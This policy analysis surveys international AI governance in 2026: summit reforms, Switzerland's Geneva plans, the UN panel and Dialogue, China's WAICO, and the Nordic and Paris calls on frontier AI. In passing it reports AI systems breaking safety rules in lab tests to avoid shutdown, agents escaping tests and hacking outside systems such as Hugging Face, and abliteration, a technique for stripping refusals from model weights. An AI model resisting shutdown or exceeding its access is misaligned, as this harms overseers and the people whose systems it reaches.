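Brookings calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) criticizes governments for creating no way to enforce their principles or hold anyone to account. Both criticisms are accurate, though the second applies to every declaration in the series.

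The complaint about civil society is more specific to New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, welcome the decision to let the public in but doubt that it gave people much say. They cite Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who pointed out that the organisers excluded civil society groups from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the technology executives attended, and that the summit's dates clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers scheduled last on the final day, in a distant room.

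Alanoca and Okolo worry that companies will define the terms of debate if nobody is there to challenge them. Their example is "sovereignty", which means little if a government runs critical services on a closed model it can't inspect. Four months later, the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrated their argument, because a country that had built its "sovereign" AI on either model would have lost it overnight.

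Participants still discussed safety in New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, the OECD held a panel on company reporting, and groups such as AI Safety Connect ran their own events. Brookings sees this as a sign that safety work is continuing in practical form, through tests and standards. Alanoca and Okolo see the same side events as where people go when the main programme has no room for them. Both interpretations can be true, but side events cannot commit governments to anything.

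### A series with no one to follow up

Each host chooses the summit's theme, guests and official programme, and no permanent staff follow up on unfinished work from earlier meetings, so nobody in New Delhi was responsible for checking what had happened to the promises made in Seoul. France had let the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds drop, and India did not revive it.

A group of thirty researchers had warned about this before Paris. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, praised the early summits but thought that they depended too much on each host's energy and expertise. The group included Bengio, Chinese scholars, a Google DeepMind employee and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit. Not all of them agreed with every recommendation. They proposed:

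- two tracks, with a core group of countries and leading AI companies working on the most advanced systems, and a wider group discussing how AI can serve the public;
- a small permanent team to work alongside each host's own staff;
- competitive bids to host, settled two years ahead and rotating between regions where possible;
- a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, working from a plan that covers several years;
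- annual summits, with technical and ministerial meetings in between to check progress on earlier promises;
- regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes.

The first proposal is the most contentious. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* suggests fifteen countries and the EU for the core group. The list includes India, China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no African or Latin American country. A small group would find it easier to agree, and the memo argues that poorer countries already have a voice on broader AI questions at the UN and elsewhere. But a catastrophe involving a frontier model would affect those countries too, and the plan would include them in discussions of AI's benefits while leaving them out of discussions of its dangers.

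Switzerland, the next summit's host, is not on the list either. The plan allowed only core members to host, so it would have excluded Switzerland, even though Velasco and colleagues also wanted neutral venues.

By July 2026 governments had adopted little of this. In an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report that hosts have been settled through 2028, close to the two years' notice they had asked for. Otherwise the series still relies on informal arrangements, agendas set by hosts and an improvised secretariat. They again call for a lasting secretariat, two tracks, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits.

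After Paris, de Zoete argued for a summit every six months because companies were releasing new models every quarter, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. The gaps between summits have instead grown, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva.

Hosts have reasons to keep things as they are. The memo acknowledges that a leader who can shape a summit to suit national interests is more likely to put time and prestige into it. A secretariat that kept bringing up the last host's promises would make hosting less attractive, and no government has offered to pay for one. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has said that it will track past and future summit commitments (Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026)). This would produce a public record, though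 governments have no obligation to answer its questions.

### Switzerland's plans for June 2027

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of communications, announced at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 that the Geneva summit would take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he said that Switzerland wanted everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI, and wanted closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. Switzerland, as the next host, has therefore kept India's priorities.

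The Swiss government set out its plan in August, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, will lead the work. Her experience at a research body that many governments fund jointly may be useful if governments want to build something similar for AI.

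The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsors but has ruled out giving them any influence over the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. This rule is sensible after the criticism of New Delhi, but it will not be easy to enforce, because the companies that can afford to sponsor a summit are also the ones whose executives hosts want as speakers.

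At an event in Bern in September, Rösti said Switzerland's most important aim for the summit was to show that it is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). France and India had similar hopes for their summits. Rösti discussed international cooperation as part of the theme of trust, since there are open questions about regulation that no country can answer alone.

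Some Swiss politicians want a more ambitious summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote in November that it must not end with just a group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*). He wants an international agreement on extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and major banks. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models, and suggests that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute could become a testing body whose findings are recognised abroad. Members from every parliamentary group backed a motion for greater ambition and more money, and the government, after some hesitation, now recommends that parliament accept it.

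Andrey's idea resembles one from Singh and colleagues, who want the Geneva summit to start talks on an institution like CERN that would audit AI models for the whole world. Most countries can't afford to audit models themselves. Like Britain's institute, such a body would depend on developers and the US government for access to unreleased American models, but it could begin with models that anyone can download.

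Alanoca and Okolo make the more modest request that the organisers help people from poorer countries attend and that they involve civil society in planning the programme. Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world, and many people from poorer countries need a visa to go there. With a budget of 6 million francs, the Swiss would have to decide early how much to spend on participants' travel.

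## The United Nations panel and dialogue, and China's rival initiatives

The second session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due to be held in New York seven weeks before the Geneva summit of June 2027. The Dialogue is open to every member state. The UN created it and a scientific panel partly for the countries that the clubs and summits leave out. China has been courting the same countries since 2023, and in July 2026 it founded an organisation in Shanghai aimed mainly at them.

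### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a non-binding text on digital technology, UN members agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue but left the details for later.

Spain and Costa Rica, neither of which leads in AI, led the negotiation of those details. The Assembly's president asked their ambassadors in November 2024 to run it, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows a first consultation in January 2025, a draft in March and a fifth reading of that draft in May. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August, eleven months after the Compact.

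The main blocs had different priorities. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the UN's large bloc of developing countries. According to the UN's account of the meeting, it said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected serious help with building AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the inclusion of companies and civil society in the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), includes provisions that each bloc wanted and excludes military AI from the work of both the panel and the Dialogue.

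Governments told the UN to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for much of the work that followed, and the panel's secretariat says it could not have gone ahead without them.

### How the UN chose forty experts

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call, select 40 candidates for their expertise and submit the list to the Assembly. He had to balance regions and genders, and could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same institution. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to take instructions from their governments.

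The UN panel's 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and eight members are from Africa. The members write the panel's reports themselves, unlike the national nominees who advise Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

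The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China.

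Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Britain asked the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

As a universal body, the Assembly could vote to appoint the panel despite opposition from the United States, but the other governments could not make the United States cooperate with the panel.

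### What the panel concluded

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its main conclusions, apart from the figures on who builds AI, were:

- AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
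- Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down.
- Access to AI does not give a country influence over it. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.
- Poor performance in smaller languages can be dangerous. Machine translation of Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides".
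- There are more than 40 kinds of AI governance instrument, and few of them measure whether they make any difference.

The members also said they could not yet judge whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic.

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised, according to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Yet the members come close to recommending policies in the same report for the United Nations. They suggest that national AI safety institutes may help countries build capacity, and call a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments and developers. These suggestions are mild, but a UN body is not the most neutral judge of whether the UN should have a larger role.

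Some researchers doubt the panel's independence more generally. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others whose title states that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The concern is reasonable because the members rely on a UN secretariat for support and on a few governments for money. The UN has tried to limit the risk by making the people who help with drafting answerable to the panel on content.

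The United Nations panel summarises existing research. It has no right to examine unreleased models or developers' internal records, which often contain the best evidence on frontier risks. The United Nations says the panel's first full report is due in 2027.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, since the rules require one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. The panel presented its findings, and participants then discussed four subjects: AI's opportunities and wider effects; the gap between countries with and without AI; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and oversight.

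Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN dialogue, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, far more states attended the dialogue than any AI summit, though some UN members did not attend.

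The written consultation beforehand drew over 1,500 submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first. In New Delhi, India had set priorities similar to those of the governments. A forum that follows the wishes of most governments will probably spend less time on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Park summit did.

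Capacity building and safety overlap, since a government that trains people to test models in its own languages advances both. Requests were usually broader, however. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress on governments' existing commitments. China's ambassador spoke in the session on AI divides. The EU's representative wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, proposed a pledge on child safety and said that all AI data centres should run on renewable energy by 2030.

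The United States attended the dialogue five months after voting against the panel. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Her emphasis was consistent with existing US policy. In remarks to the Security Council the previous September, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

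Governments did not negotiate a declaration. The co-chairs wrote a summary instead, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, boils down to four "areas of emerging convergence":

- AI is promising, but countries must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment.
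- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs could call these points areas of convergence because hardly anyone would disagree with them. None of the points covers testing frontier models or keeping control of them, although safe AI had been one of the four discussion topics.

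### What New York is supposed to produce

The second session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, has the harder task of producing the Dialogue's first negotiated result. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations so that governments can agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

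At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's members serve until February 2029. The Dialogue's future is less secure, because the resolution describes it as annual but makes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. Some participants at a Brookings meeting in July took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and no seat in the G7, the G20, the OECD or the network of testing institutes. In New York, its ambassador will be a co-chair and help draft a text for all UN members. No other AI forum gives such a small state that role, but she will need consensus, so she can't simply write what her government wants.

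### The Security Council's briefing on frontier AI

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council has only fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member. The United States and China are among the five members that can veto those decisions.

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In the preceding months, AI agents had escaped from tests and got into the systems of outside companies and governments. France argued that AI was a matter of international security because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry available to people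 who would misuse it.

Four outside speakers addressed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals. All four wanted better reporting or disclosure of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an incident; the OECD had already written one in 2024 for a smaller group of countries. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that no government would oppose, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify them. Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done, and worried about a few firms and countries holding all the powerful AI.

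The two leading states disagreed about whether governments should act together. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he added that fast progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China's position as support for shared global governance.

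China's position sounds more cooperative and may well be, but stating it committed China to little. Fu did not agree to let foreigners inspect a Chinese model. Russia also supported human control of AI but insisted that each state decide on its own controls.

A briefing does not commit the Council to anything, and either leading state could veto a resolution. But France made both governments state their positions in front of the people who build the models. The more concrete steps of those weeks came from outside the Council. A group made up mostly of states that do not lead in AI issued a joint call, and Washington and Beijing reached a narrow arrangement on AI incidents.

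### China's initiative and its group of friends

China set out its general position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles with no members or staff. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's ideas: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. Both ideas appeal to governments that don't want the US or the EU to decide which systems they may use.

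In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building, a few months after an American-led one on safe and trustworthy AI. That December, China and Zambia followed up the Chinese-led resolution by forming a "group of friends" at the UN, diplomats' term for an informal group of states that promote a cause, to support international cooperation on AI capacity-building. Such a group can hold workshops and coordinate what its members say in negotiations, but it can't make decisions that bind its members.

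### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more substantial because it is based on an intergovernmental agreement. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Global Dialogue opened. Guterres attended the signing. According to Fudan University (2026) and SESEC's list of members, seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, and Dominica also joined.

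That list, from early August, has 37 members:

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO, and neither has India. By August more than a third of its members were African, although participants in the Brookings meeting said it had few African members. It formally existed, with a headquarters in Shanghai and plans for a decision-making Council and a Secretariat, but it had not settled who would lead it and had almost no record to judge.

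WAICO has three priorities: helping countries build AI capacity, matching those that need AI tools with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN. Testing frontier models is not a priority, though the founders mention reducing risk. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) notes that, at the Shanghai conference, China offered developing countries 5,000 training places. Chinese officials also published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

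Some of the Brookings participants called WAICO an exercise in optics without clear commitments. They also said that Chinese companies had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had by making promises. The second point is strong because anyone can download those models without joining an organization. But the 5,000 training places are easier to measure than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and even a few trained people would make a noticeable difference to a ministry with no AI specialists.

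SESEC asks whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Most members have little AI industry of their own, so a country that gets its training, software and advice from China may follow Chinese standards without deciding to. The same could happen with American standards in a country that accepts the American offer of "sovereign" AI.

Several smaller members of WAICO have so far avoided choosing between it and other AI bodies, though Washington and Beijing tend to see these bodies as rivals. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes.

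### The case for including everyone

Supporters of universal forums argue first that a small group of governments has a weak claim to decide on everyone's behalf. The best evidence for this is that 118 countries are outside the main discussions. Guterres said that the Dialogue gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time (ITU, 2026). The European Union, whose members have seats in nearly every other forum, also called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

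A government may also find it harder to dismiss a warning as Western propaganda, or as an excuse to hold back poorer countries, when experts from 37 countries wrote it.

Critics reply that the UN is too slow. The first session of the Dialogue came 22 months after the Global Digital Compact, while the G7 wrote its code for developers in about five months. The panel was much quicker. It produced its preliminary report in about three months and, in September, a brief on misaligned agents, two months after one of the incidents the brief examined. Most of the delay came from negotiating the rules, which the UN does not have to do again unless the 2027 review reopens them.

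The complaint about vague texts is harder to answer. Several people at the Brookings meeting found the Geneva discussion abstract and could not see what would come next. But the Carolina Principles and the New Delhi Declaration, which came from smaller forums, are vague too. Adding another 100 countries slows drafting, but the wording probably depends more on what the two leading states will accept.

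In New York, governments could agree on common understandings loose enough for Kratsios to accept, or a large majority could back something firmer without the United States, as it did when it appointed the panel in February. That worked because the panel needed only scientists, a secretariat and a few donors. Getting access to unreleased models would be harder because it would require cooperation from AI companies, most of which are American.

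## The 2026 calls by Finland, Norway, France and their partners

In the autumn of 2026, two overlapping groups of states that do not lead in AI wrote their own texts on frontier AI, outside the established forums. Norway and Finland led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September. Only political leaders signed it, and most of its demands were for others to act. France led the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published on 9 November, which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

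### How Norway and Finland gathered signatures

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI by mid-September, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The week before, Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

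Less than a week later, Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call on the Monday of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. They explained their reasons in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Executives at the largest American AI companies had recently warned about where their own firms were heading, and the UN Secretary-General had called uncontrolled AI an existential risk. Stubb said that people could respond to AI by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and that cooperation was the right choice.

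The launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain;
- in Asia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
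- in Africa, Kenya and South Africa;
- Australia and Canada.

Other counts are higher. Stanciuc, a day later, reported 21 countries and the Commission, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gave 22 countries. Both probably counted names instead of countries, since there are 22 names, or 21 without the Commission. A late signature is also possible, because the organisers left the text open to other leaders.

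Norway was an unlikely organiser because it had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and has no seat in the international network of testing institutes. The group it assembled spanned some diplomatic divides, as it included Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which had joined China's new AI organisation in Shanghai that summer. But Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign, and no Latin American country signed.

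### What the leaders asked for

The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
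3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand is the strictest, but the leaders addressed it to the wrong people, since only a government can make a test mandatory. None of the signatories promised to pass a law. The EU countries on the list already have rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, but most of the others would have to write new ones. The point about access is more useful because an evaluator who can only chat with a finished model may miss a danger that the developer's internal records would reveal. The leaders did not say who would decide how much access is enough.

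Their second demand would help governments that learn about failures late or from the news. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California, officials in Nairobi could check their own systems for the same weakness. The OECD's common definition of an AI incident is a starting point. However, the leaders committed no money to their promise of expertise for every region, and without money a ministry that can't assess a frontier model now will not be able to later.

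The proposed institution depends on the other two demands. If governments agreed on a threshold, such as a model's ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, the institution would need test results to know that a model had crossed it, and would have to trust whoever ran the test. It would then call a meeting of states, but the leaders did not say what those states could do next. The signatories only wanted to explore the idea. Stubb, who was one of them, went further and encouraged UN members to take action so that such institutions would exist.

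### Who stayed out in September

When Stanciuc reported on the Call, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed it, and neither had the United States and China, the two governments with the most direct power over frontier developers.

President Trump made the American position clear in New York the day after the launch, when he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The other absences are harder to explain. Britain hoped to mediate between the United States and China during its G20 presidency in 2027, which gave it a reason to avoid a text that Washington disliked. France was planning its own meeting. China says it favours a UN role in AI governance, but verification could mean letting foreigners examine Chinese models, which it has not offered to do.

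Singapore, which works with both leading states, did sign. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026).

### The meeting at the Élysée

Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. That was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, but the United States did not sign the call.

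The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the founding signatories:

- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.
- Civil society: LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

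A day later the Dutch government published a different list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, making nine governments, and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The organisers had left the text open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra governments. Sakana AI may have been left out by mistake or may have withdrawn.

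Five of the six founding governments, all but France, had also signed the September Call. Macron had brought in the companies, but most of the Nordic leaders' coalition had not joined him. Fifteen of the countries that had signed in September, including Germany, Singapore and Kenya, were on neither list in November, and nor was the European Commission.

Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Of the ten companies that did sign, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised there, so its new signature deserves some scepticism. Several of the other five do not compete at the frontier of general-purpose models. Synthesia, for example, makes video presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built.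 Hugging Face had a more immediate reason to care about incidents, because AI agents in a test run by OpenAI had hacked it that summer.

Britain also signed, although it had refused to endorse the Paris statement of 2025, partly because that text did not address hard questions of national security. This time the signatories named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. After the meeting, Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

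### What governments and companies promised in Paris

Governments, researchers and developers said they would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and testing tools. They thought the network of testing institutes could help make results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, leaving out anything sensitive, and to create a public repository. The repository could hold test results, benchmarks and instructions for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

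A shared format would fix a problem from the network's first joint exercise, in which three institutes got different scores from the same model until they compared their code. It would let an institute in Oslo see how another team had run its test, even if Norway had no access to the model. But the word "non-sensitive" could exclude many of the most worrying results, which a developer or a security agency would often want to withhold. The signatories named nobody to settle disputes about what is sensitive.

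On accountability, the signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This commitment requires only as much as the national standards do, so a developer in a country with no binding standards could meet it without changing anything.

The developers made some more specific promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, along with their limitations and known risks.
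- They will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing arrangements.
- They will put in place ways to shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on a clear system of internal governance, with adequate resources and independent oversight.

The signatories also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique for editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. It is a particular problem for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The signatories wanted to address this risk and keep the benefits of open models, but they did not say how. They included Mistral and Hugging Face, so a promise to restrict open releases was unlikely.

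Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If an AI agent that an American company was testing disabled a Norwegian hospital, it might be unclear which country's courts could hear the case and who should pay. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

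The signatories used more cautious language about incidents. They committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and called rapid alerts "essential". On the details, they recognised the value of classifying incidents consistently, sharing timely information about serious ones and exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

### The two texts, clause by clause

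Together, the texts cover more topics than any earlier summit declaration, but most of their clauses have precedents.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation where appropriate | Bletchley understanding on testing (2023), voluntary |
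| Standards | Governments coordinate them | Governments, researchers and developers build a common framework and publish findings | G7 plans at Évian (2026) |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | All signatories share information and explore a mechanism | G7 code of conduct (2023) |
| Shutdown | No specific clause | Developers must be able to stop models they control | OECD clause on safe shutdown (2024) |
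| Thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | No clause | Company thresholds agreed at Seoul (2024) |
| Liability | No clause | Governments see a need for clearer law | No close equivalent in the summit declarations |
| Whistleblowers | No clause | Governments offer protected channels | No close equivalent in the summit declarations |
| International body | UN members explore creating one | No new body; existing networks help | UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025), without powers to verify |

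At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to choose their own thresholds and judge whether they had crossed them. The most original idea in September 2026 was Stubb and Støre's proposal to give states a role, through an international institution, when a model becomes dangerous. The French text contains no similar proposal. Its signatories cited the Seoul commitments with approval but did not repeat the promises to set thresholds and to hold back a model that exceeds them, so on that subject the companies promised less in 2026 than some of them had in 2024.

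The shutdown promise is stronger than its OECD precedent because it comes from the developers and includes unreleased models. Including those models matters when agents have caused trouble during tests. But the promise is hard to check from outside, because an evaluator would have to see the mechanism work on a running model, and the developers did not promise to allow that.

Some of the other clauses are easier to check. Anyone can see whether a public repository exists, whether institutes have published results in the same format and whether a government has opened a channel for whistleblowers. But it would be almost impossible to prove that a signatory had failed to "recognize the value" of better reporting.

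Neither group set a deadline, although the deadline agreed at Seoul had pushed several companies to publish their safety frameworks just in time. The EU's Code of Practice sets time limits for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had already signed it. The promise in Paris to share "timely" information therefore added little to their duties in Europe.

The published versions of the French text differ on verification. In the Canadian version, the signatories wanted urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The versions from the Élysée and the Dutch government add verification to that list. Canada may have published an earlier draft. The word appears only in the introduction, and none of the detailed commitments explains who would verify what.

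### Critics and the organisers' case

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' concern in September but wanted much more. Anthony Aguirre, its president, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause serious harm. He also said countries should close their markets to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

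Aguirre and the leaders agree more than their tone suggests, since a licence before release would presumably need the kind of test that the September Call demands. They differ on what happens if a model fails. Aguirre's plan would bar the company from selling it. Stubb, Støre and their partners wanted the test to be mandatory but named no consequence for failing it, so a developer could still release the model unless national law stopped it.

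The institute also wants to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Its policy director made this demand central to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response to the September Call. Neither group of signatories mentioned the practice. The shutdown promise in Paris came closest, since it would give a company the means to stop a system during internal research, but it would not require the company to do so.

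CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Paris Call was too weak, Stanciuc reported. The criticism is fair, because there is no penalty for breaking its promises and the signatories did not agree on a common limit to the risk a developer may take.

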